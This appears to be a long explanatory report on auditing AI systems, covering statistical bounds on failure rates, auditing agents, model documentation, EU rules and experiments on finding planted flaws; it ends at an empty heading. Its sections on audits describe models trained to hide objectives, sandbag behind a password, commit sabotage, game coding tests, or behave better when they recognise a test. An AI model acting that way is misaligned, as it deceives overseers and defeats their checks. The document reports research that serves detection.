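Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5% for some failure rate, a clean result rules out that rate with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

p ≈ 3/n

so 300 clean trials support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. A claim of less than one failure in a million needs about three million clean trials.

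A system will pass reliably only if its true failure rate is well below the claimed limit. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, which meets the 1% requirement, still has a 78% chance of at least one failure in 300 trials. A developer could instead plan to allow one failure, but would then need about 470 trials to support the same claim.

The bound also depends on how the auditor chose the trials. Two hundred sentences generated from one template aren't 200 independent trials, because a model that fails on one will often fail on the rest. The trials must also match the mix of inputs in real use. If a driving system completes 300 trials without a failure but only 30 of them took place at night, the upper bound on its failure rate at night is about 10%.

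### Choosing tests after seeing results

An auditor who tests enough groups will find an apparent weakness by chance. If a model has no weak groups and the auditor runs independent tests on 20 of them, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If none of the four skin types had varied more than expected by chance, there would have been about an 11% chance that at least one reached p = 0.03. D'Amour and colleagues call the skin-type result exploratory.

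The usual correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of groups, giving 0.25% for each of the 20. The stricter threshold makes real weaknesses harder to confirm, and the correction works only if the auditor lists the groups before seeing any results. Auditors often follow up whatever looks suspicious and stop once they feel sure, which also invalidates ordinary tests. An auditor who checks the p-value after every new case and is willing to continue indefinitely will eventually find a "significant" failure, even in a sound model.

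Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, offer a method that allows both habits. It treats an audit as a series of bets. Suppose the requirement is at least 90% accuracy in every group that makes up 5% or more of the inputs. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1, picks a group, and bets that the model is only 70% accurate there. After each answer, the stake is multiplied by

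(probability of that result at 70% accuracy) / (probability of that result at 90% accuracy)

A correct answer multiplies the auditor's stake by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, and a wrong answer multiplies it by 0.3/0.1 = 3. If the model is 90% accurate, the average multiplier is 0.9 × (0.7/0.9) + 0.1 × 3 = 1, so on average the auditor gains nothing, and loses if the model is more accurate than that.

The chance of the stake ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, an auditor could profit on average by stopping at 20, which is impossible in a game with no expected gain. This limit holds however the auditor chooses the next group and whenever they stop, provided they place each bet before seeing the answer. For example, five wrong answers in the first 14 would bring the stake to 3⁵ × (0.7/0.9)⁹ ≈ 25, enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the model breaks the requirement.

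More elaborate versions adjust the bet as the auditor learns. Zhou and colleagues tried them on a system that extracts facts about patients' housing, drug use and other circumstances from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. Without being given the categories, the automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak ones. Across the experiments, some audits reached a conclusion after as few as 20 cases.

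A pass in such an audit is harder to interpret than a failure. A second set of bets tests whether the auditor's strategy would find a failing group, and it can't begin until the auditor has used up a budget of cases fixed in advance. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under any valid method, the chance of certifying a pass before then is no higher than the chance of a false alarm. A pass also means only that the auditor's strategy wasn't finding a weakness, because the statistics control false alarms but finding a weakness still depends on the auditor's skill. In their simulations, auditors who sampled evenly from known groups often passed models with a real failing group.

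### Auditing agents for language models

A chatbot or coding agent can misbehave partway through a long task, so auditors need to test whole conversations as well as single questions. Writing these test conversations by hand is slow, and developers now use other language models to do it. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, a person gives an auditor model a short instruction, such as to look for sycophancy. The auditor invents a scenario, plays the user and simulates any tools the target model tries to use. A third model, the judge, then scores the transcript. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios to the tool's library.

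This lets researchers explore many suspicions with only minutes of human work on each. Researchers at Anthropic have used Petri to simulate workplaces where a misbehaving agent could plausibly do harm, and found several kinds of concerning behaviour. In another study, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to commit sabotage.

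Audit scores are hard to use as failure rates. The auditor can normally return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach, according to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026). A persistent auditor may therefore find a failure that ordinary users would rarely encounter. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that results can also change with the background material the auditor receives.

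Comparing models requires keeping the audit as constant as possible. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) generated 36 scenarios about self-preservation once, then used the same set on every model, including copies trained with three different seeds. The researchers also audited one copy three times to see how much the score varied when the model stayed the same. A difference between two models that is smaller than this variation could easily be noise. Even if a model behaved well in all 36 scenarios, its failure rate in situations of the same kind could still be as high as about 8% under the 3/n rule.

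### Models that recognise tests

A language model may detect that a scenario is artificial and behave better than it would in real use. Invented companies, implausible emails or crude imitations of software can reveal the test. The audit would then underestimate the danger, and running more scenarios of the same quality wouldn't help.

One remedy is to make the tests more realistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, gave the auditor system prompts, tool descriptions and code from real deployments instead of making it invent them. In audits for reward hacking, this raised the "realism win rate", the share of comparisons in which the audit was judged more realistic, from 4.6% to 32.8%. The auditor also got more computing time to criticise and revise its scenarios. Together, the changes roughly tripled the realism win rate and made target models much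 less likely to remark, unprompted, that they were being tested.

Making the reward-hacking audits more realistic didn't significantly change how often the models cheated. This may mean the models behaved the same way whether or not they suspected a test. But even the improved audits lost about two-thirds of the comparisons, so the models may still have recognised many of them. Counting a model's remarks about being tested can't show how many it recognised, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

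### What a prospective trial adds

Testing a model's outputs can't show what happens once people act on those outputs. Doctors, for example, may ignore correct warnings or trust false ones. A prospective trial measures these effects by introducing the system for some people but not others and following both groups.

Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists using AI examined the mammograms of one group, and two radiologists without AI examined those of the other. The researchers then counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. This count matters because it includes cancers that the radiologists missed. Sensitivity was calculated as

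sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

It was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and the AI group had no more false alarms. Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could have been due to chance, even in such a large trial.

The higher sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. For every 100 cancers in the group without AI, about 74 were found at screening and 26 afterwards, as interval cancers. A 12% reduction would leave 23 interval cancers in an AI group of the same size, about three fewer. For sensitivity to be 80.5%, radiologists must then have found about 95 cancers at screening, some 21 more than without AI. Finding a cancer early can save a life, but some of the extra ones might have grown too slowly to do harm, and it would take longer follow-up to tell.

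Interim results had also shown that AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, so a clinic could benefit even if the number of interval cancers stayed the same. But the trial tested particular software in Swedish screening, so a clinic with different scanners or a newer software version would still need to test the software under its own conditions.

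## What must be documented, and how well is it done?

To judge whether a model will suit its scanners and patients, a clinic needs to know what data the developer used and how the model performed on different groups. Developers can record this in several standard documents, each describing a dataset, a model or a whole product.

### Datasheets and cards

In the electronics industry, every component comes with a datasheet that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed the same for datasets. Their datasheet is a list of questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection and suitable uses. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) suggests adding a few questions about security to help with problems such as poisoning.

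Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements in 2018 for collections of text and speech. A data statement records which variety of a language the data contains, who spoke or wrote it, and who annotated it. Knowing who the annotators were would matter a great deal for the tweets by Chicago teenagers, since outsiders can easily misread them.

*Data Cards* (2022) offers a more structured template that includes the suitable and unsuitable uses a dataset's creators know of.

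Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) says the card has nine sections, which include the model's intended and out-of-scope uses, the data used to evaluate it, and results for each relevant group and for combinations of groups. One of the two original example cards described a smile detector.

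These formats suit a classifier better than a chatbot. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that model cards predate today's general-purpose models and have no dedicated place for safety tests. The leading AI laboratories now publish long system cards with their new models, covering ordinary performance, safeguards and tests for dangerous abilities. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format that combines a developer's report with records of the test runs and information about the benchmarks.

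All of these documents describe a system, whereas a safety case has to argue that the system is safe enough to use.

### A worked example

Suppose a company builds WoundCheck, a classifier that estimates from a photograph whether a surgical wound is infected. Here is part of its datasheet, with questions adapted from Gebru and colleagues' list:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What does the dataset contain? | 10,000 photographs of 4,000 patients, with 800 labelled "infected" |
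| Does it identify subgroups? | 9,300 photographs show lighter skin and 700 show darker skin |
| What does the label record? | Whether a doctor prescribed antibiotics within a week |
| Who collected the data, and how? | Nurses at two hospitals took the photographs with ward cameras |
| Are there recommended splits? | 8,000 photographs for development and 2,000 for testing, chosen at random |
| Are there known errors or sources of noise? | None known |

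A careful reader would notice three problems. Only 7% of the photographs show darker skin. The label is an imperfect proxy for infection, because doctors sometimes prescribe antibiotics as a precaution and sometimes miss an infection. The random split also causes leakage. If a patient has three photographs and one is in the test set, there is a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) that at least one of the others is in the development data.

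The model card might include these entries:

| Section | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Patients photograph their wound at home with a phone and learn whether to call the hospital |
| Evaluation data | The 2,000 test photographs |
| Metric | Sensitivity, the share of "infected" photographs that the model flags |
| Results | 144 of 160 overall (90%), 137 of 149 on lighter skin (92%), 7 of 11 on darker skin (64%) |
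| Caveats | Performance may vary with image quality |

The results by skin tone show a possible hazard that can't be seen in the overall figure. But with only 11 cases, the 95% confidence interval for darker skin runs from about 31% to 89%, so the company needs more data before it can say how bad the problem is. The choice of metric is also a concern, because a model that flagged every wound would have a sensitivity of 100%, and the card gives no figure for false alarms.

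One document records that the photographs came from ward cameras, and the other that patients will use phones. This mismatch is a hazard that a reader can notice only by reading both.

Now suppose the nurses laid a paper ruler beside any wound they thought was infected, to record its size, and the model learned to treat a ruler as a sign of infection. Nobody at the company noticed, so "none known" is an honest answer. The test photographs contain rulers too, so the model card's results look good, but patients at home don't use rulers and the model may miss their infections. To find this out, somebody would have to look through the photographs or test the model on copies with the ruler removed.

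### Cards on Hugging Face

Most of the evidence on how developers document their models comes from Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model with or without a model card. A 2024 survey by Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 cards. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), only 44.2% of models had a card, and the cards followed no consistent structure. Developers filled in the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often.

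Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou studied 7,433 dataset cards in 2024 and found a similar gap. Creators wrote most about a dataset's description and structure, and least about what to consider before using it.

By 2025, more models had cards. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) surveyed about two million models and found cards for 67.04% of them. The shortest card had 11 characters, and half had no more than about 238 words, which leaves little room for the kind of detail in the WoundCheck example.

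Studies of model cards' content found that developers describe how a model works more often than when not to use it. In *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), more than 90% of 100 cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, and roughly 60% covered out-of-scope uses. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. These 18 had a median length of 1,038.5 words, more than twice that of popular cards in general, which probably include such sections less often.

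*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) tried to turn model pages into AI bills of materials, which are machine-readable inventories of what went into a model. Across 97,940 records, the average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100, and model-card documentation was among the weakest categories. All of these studies measured whether information was present without checking whether it was true.

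The surveys also include many hobby projects, whose authors may see no reason to write a long card. Documentation for well-known releases has gaps too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked 16 notable models with downloadable weights and found that none came with the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

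*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the latest edition of an index that scores large AI companies on what they disclose about their flagship models. For this edition, the team drew up 100 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to 13 companies. Two team members scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The team then sent each company its scores and let it respond, which raised the average score by 9.71 points.

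The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The indicators fall into three groups:

| Subject | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| What went into the model, such as data and computing power | 34 | 9.2 |
| The model itself, including its abilities and risks | 30 | 13.8 |
| How people use it, and the developer's policies | 36 | 17.8 |

Companies scored lowest on disclosing the information that data auditors need most. Midjourney and Mistral scored zero in the first group, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored at most 3 out of 34. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so outsiders couldn't tell from these disclosures how much contamination had inflated the models' test scores.

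The average was 58 in 2024, but the fall doesn't reflect a change in openness alone. The team rewrote the indicators in 2025 and made several stricter. The set of companies also changed, and 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Still, Wan and colleagues found cases in which a company had stopped disclosing certain information. For example, AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, no longer gave the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training.

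Even public information can be hard to find. For the six companies that sent no report, the researchers searched by hand and with an AI agent. On average, the agent found more than the researchers on 13 indicators per company and less on eight.

The index covers models from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, so its figures may be out of date. More recently, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of frontier models still rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks.

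### Does documentation change what people do?

In a small intervention alongside their survey, Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had a sparse card or none, and found that the new cards were moderately associated with higher weekly downloads. A clear card may well make a model easier to adopt, but downloads don't show whether users chose a more suitable model or avoided an unsafe use. A card could also increase harm if it attracts users who don't read about the model's limitations.

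A better experiment would give some development teams a datasheet to fill in and others none, then count the flaws each group fixed before release. Ribeiro and colleagues ran a similar experiment on testing, in which a short list of abilities to check more than doubled the number of bugs people found. A list of questions about data could plausibly help too, but a tester can try out a sentence in seconds, while a team that finds a bad label may have to collect new data.

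### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act requires some documentation for high-risk systems, such as those that score loan applicants or select job candidates. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires training, validation and test data to be relevant to the system's purpose, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and accurate as the developer can make them. Developers must write down their assumptions about what the data measure, examine the data for biases, and identify gaps that would prevent compliance. They must also take account of the place and setting where people will use the system.

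The article sets no numerical thresholds, so a company could argue that 7% is "sufficiently representative" of patients with darker skin, and a regulator could disagree. But the duty to state assumptions would require WoundCheck's developers to explain why a prescription is a good measure of infection.

Under the European Commission's *Article 11*, a developer must prepare technical documentation before selling the system or putting it into service, and keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the contents. They include:

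- datasheets on where the training data came from and how people selected, labelled and cleaned it
- what the developers designed the system to optimise
- accuracy for specific groups, and foreseeable unintended outcomes
- why the performance metrics are appropriate
- dated test reports, signed by the people responsible

This list covers the data, the learning method, the model and the metric, so it is close to what an auditor would ask for. It is meant to let the authorities check compliance, and Article 11 itself doesn't require the developer to publish it. Smaller firms can use a simplified form, which the Commission must create.

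As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on 8 July, postponed both. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as lending and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

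A lack of technical standards was one reason for the delay, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, was ready.

### Summaries of training data

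Rules for general-purpose models already apply. Developers of these models must publish a summary of the training content, using a template that the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes. The summary covers public and private datasets, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data, and how the developer removed illegal content. Large companies must list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped.

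The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Compliance started slowly. By 12 January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found five summaries, none from a major developer. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

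The summary's main purpose is to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights. It may show an auditor that a model was trained on data from a particular forum, but it wouldn't reveal wrong labels, missing groups or 250 poisoned documents.

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners, the kinds of data or labels, and whether they cleaned the data or used synthetic data. It doesn't require them to report how well the model works for different groups.

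The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices comes closer to a combined datasheet and model card. It recommends that manufacturers describe where their data came from, explain how well the data represent the intended patients, and report performance for subgroups. It also includes a sample model card. Guidance isn't binding, but a company that wants permission to sell a device has a strong incentive to follow it.

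### Is it worth the effort?

Supporters of documentation argue that it makes developers face awkward questions while they can still change the data. Someone at WoundCheck who has to write that the label records "whether a doctor prescribed antibiotics" may realise that this isn't the same as infection. Documentation also helps outsiders decide what to check. A datasheet for Epic's first sepsis model would have listed billing codes as the source of the labels, giving hospitals a reason to test the model against their own definition of sepsis.

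The first objection is that documentation takes too much work. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments mainly allowed more time to comply. One company that declined to take part in the transparency index said its team was too busy. Writing a datasheet takes much less work during collection, when the people who took the photographs can still be asked about them. Language models can also help, and *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) explores having one write the card. But a language model can't supply a fact that nobody recorded, such as the nurses' use of rulers.

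Vague answers are another problem. "Performance may vary with image quality" is true of nearly every image classifier and is therefore of little use. *AI Data Development* (2025) proposes scoring each answer in a datasheet. A clearly stated purpose earns 1 point, a vague one 0 and a missing one −1. This discourages evasion, but a clear, false answer such as "The labels record infection" would still get full marks.

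Companies also want to protect trade secrets, and Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits give them another reason not to disclose their training data. But IBM satisfied all 34 indicators on what went into its model, so a commercial developer can disclose a great deal. Its business customers may reward this more than the users of a consumer chatbot would. Where publication really would do damage, a developer can show the full record to a regulator or an auditor in confidence, although everyone else then has to trust the regulator's or auditor's judgement.

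Developers can list a limitation and release the model anyway, which seems to be the hardest objection to answer. The card for Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator from 2022, has sections on misuse, limitations and bias, and includes a warning that the training data contained adult material. Developers could read this and still build on the model. The card couldn't include the links to child abuse images in LAION-5B, because researchers didn't report them until the following year.

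A limitation is more likely to have consequences if the developer ties it to a decision, as the AMLAS method does with its requirements. WoundCheck's card could state that the company won't offer the product to patients with darker skin until it has measured sensitivity for them to within five percentage points. If sensitivity is about 90%, that takes 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 140 photographs of infected wounds on darker skin. The test set has 11, and the whole dataset probably has fewer than 60, so the company would have to collect more before offering the product to these patients.

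## How often do audits find the flaws that matter?

Nobody knows what share of real flaws audits find, because the ones they miss can't be counted. Researchers therefore plant a flaw in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. For products already in use, there is less evidence, and most of it concerns what companies did after an audit.

### Searching for planted flaws

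The best-known experiment appears in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025. They trained a language model to give answers that reward models, the programs that score answers during training, would rate highly, even when this made the answers worse. The model learned about these programs' quirks, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, from invented documents. It also learned not to reveal its aim. Four teams had up to three days to work out what was wrong with it.

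Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth had neither and failed. Four teams are too few to prove that access made the difference, but the data was clearly useful, because a team could find the invented documents by searching it. An audit for accidental flaws would rarely have such a written description to find.

In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, a single AI agent attempted the same task and succeeded 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Searching the training data was again key, along with tools for looking inside the network. The agent may do worse on other models, since Anthropic had also used this model to develop the agent.

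*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations or a slight bias towards Russia's interests. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, investigated each model and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. When the agent could use only ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a second model write many passages for the flawed model to continue as plain text.

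How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered about as much as the tools. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest type, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. The agent also failed to follow up good evidence. When one model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected answers, a tool revealed internal activity about test inputs and outputs, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

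Audits may sometimes miss a planted behaviour because the model rarely shows it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compared 13 AuditBench models with the unaltered Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed the planted behaviour in more than half of their replies to relevant prompts and clearly more often than the unaltered model. The success rates above come from larger models, in which Sheshadri and colleagues had checked that the behaviours were present.

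### Missed flaws and false alarms

Auditors can also wrongly flag sound models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could recognise sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability during tests. One team prepared five language models, two of which did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The team also trained models to have odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

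A team of three or four auditors spent up to 160 person-hours examining five models, two of which were sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). They judged only one model correctly, flagging all three harmless models and missing one sandbagger. With a further 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they judged two correctly. Calling every model harmless would have been correct for three of the five. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full abilities, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was more useful for restoring performance than for detecting sandbagging.

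Auditors do better when a model isn't hiding anything. In the sabotage study by Treutlein and colleagues, one person caught all three saboteurs within two hours and also cleared two harmless models. The auditing agent's report and scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had flagged the revealing conversations individually, but they barely affected the average scores across about 2,100. The person found those conversations by reading the ones that scored highest.

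The highest success rate comes from a much narrower task. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained models on stroke patients' records and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. GPT-6 Astra could only request predictions, yet it found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs and nearly always listed it first. But the flaws were large. One kind lowered the predicted log-odds of death for some group of patients by 1, which reduces a predicted risk of 50% to 27%. The prompt also named the three kinds of problem to look for. A simple script written by people who knew these kinds found all 24 flaws.

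GPT-6 Astra reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of these reports, and 60% of them failed. Most of the failed reports described something real but small, but 15% of the 1,089 described something the program couldn't find in the model. GPT-6 Astra also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models with no planted flaw. A hospital using such an auditor would need to check each report before acting on it.

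### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

A planted flaw may be easier to find than a real one. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of the network, whereas a flaw that emerges during ordinary training may be more spread out. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this on 61 small language models. They planted the same behaviours by seven methods and adjusted the training to make them about equally strong. Mixing the behaviour into one of the model's normal training stages, which is closer to how a real flaw would arise, often made it harder for tools to detect from the network's internal activity.

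Other differences make planted flaws harder to find. Taylor and colleagues' models were trained to fool auditors, which wouldn't be true of a model with an accidental flaw. Planting a flaw can also damage the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that models that had lost some general ability were harder to interpret with one common tool. They saw a similar pattern after planting biases in medical reasoning, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women. So nobody can convert AuditBench's 58% into a success rate for real flaws. Planted flaws are also limited to those a researcher thought of, so they leave out the unexpected flaws that auditors most need to catch.

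### Audits inside a company

In 2020 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, mostly at Google, set out a process for companies to audit their own systems before release, in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. It has five stages:

1. **Scoping:** the auditors establish what the product is for, which principles it must respect and whom it could harm.
2. **Mapping:** they find out who built each part and who will be affected, and interview the staff.
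3. **Artifact collection:** they gather the documents, such as datasheets and model cards, and note what is missing.
4. **Testing:** they try to make the system fail, and rank the risks by likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection:** they compare the results with the principles from the first stage and agree with the developers on repairs, or on not releasing the product.

The interviews might matter most for WoundCheck, the invented wound classifier, because a nurse could mention the paper rulers that neither document recorded. Internal auditors can talk to the nurses and see everything else, but they work for the company whose product they may have to stop. Raji and colleagues illustrated the process with hypothetical products, so they don't report how many flaws it catches.

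### Gender Shades

Outsiders with no special access have also had an effect. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and used them to test three companies' software for guessing a person's gender. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The table gives the error rates.

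| Company | Lighter-skinned men, first test | Darker-skinned women, first test | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, and found error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women. The contrast with the three named companies suggests that public criticism pushed those three to improve, although five companies is a small sample. The second audit also reused the first audit's photographs, so a company could have improved more on those than on faces in general.

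### New York City's hiring law

New York City began enforcing a law in July 2023 under which employers may not use certain automated hiring tools without an independent bias audit from the past year. They must publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. For each sex and racial group, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the group selected most often

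If a tool selects 20% of women and 25% of men, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio. It also doesn't require the audit to test whether the tool picks good employees, so a tool that chose at random would score very well.

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break New York City's law on hiring tools, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. But an employer with a bad audit result has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply. Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one breach, while state auditors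 who looked at the same companies found at least 17 possible breaches.

### Access and independence

Auditors who see only a model's outputs can show that it fails, as in Gender Shades, but usually not why. To find the cause, they may need the weights, the training data or staff who can explain what was never documented. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) note in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that more independent auditors tend to have less access. Internal teams see everything, hired auditors see part, and outside researchers see only what the public sees.

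AI companies have recently tried to offer both. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes an earlier arrangement in which outside laboratories used their own methods to test early versions of its models. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and let assessors work inside their companies. The terms below come from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

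| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as for its own risk staff | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Control over publication | No veto, but can redact information in narrow categories set in advance | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

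METR may also comment on Anthropic's redactions, and soon did so in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. In an accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* disclosed only the non-public information that the companies had approved.

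SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, and some METR employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, which the rules for financial auditors might not allow. METR discloses these ties, and it wrote in an older statement that it hadn't meant to claim to be auditing anything or providing meaningful oversight. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so it can now afford more staff.

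Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Developers won't be able to cancel these audits, but the legal requirement doesn't by itself make the auditors independent.

### Can an audit make things worse?

Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned of "audit washing" in 2022. A company can choose a narrow question and a friendly auditor, then advertise the result as proof that its product is fair or safe. Customers may then trust a faulty system more than they would have without an audit.

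The best evidence on this danger comes from outside AI. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, though the true figures were usually higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors' reports became more accurate, and the plants reduced their pollution. These results support the defenders of auditing, who say that it works if the company doesn't control the auditor. They also suggest that the New York law's weakness lies in its design rather than in auditing itself.

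Defenders of audits add other conditions. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face says expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Vadlamani and colleagues want a measurable standard agreed in advance, and illustrate the need with the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. Journalists at ProPublica objected that black defendants who didn't reoffend were more likely to be rated high-risk than white defendants who didn't. The developer replied that black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend.

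A tool that predicts reoffending can be right equally often when it flags people in two groups, yet wrongly flag a larger share of non-reoffenders in one of them. Suppose each group has 1,000 people. In the first, 500 people reoffend, and the tool flags 500 people, 300 of whom reoffend. In the second, 300 people reoffend, and the tool flags 300 people, 180 of whom reoffend. A flag is right 60% of the time in both groups, but the tool wrongly flags 200 of the 500 non-reoffenders in the first (40%) and 120 of the 700 in the second (17%). Without an agreed standard, one auditor could pass this tool and another fail it.

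### Flaws that appear only in use

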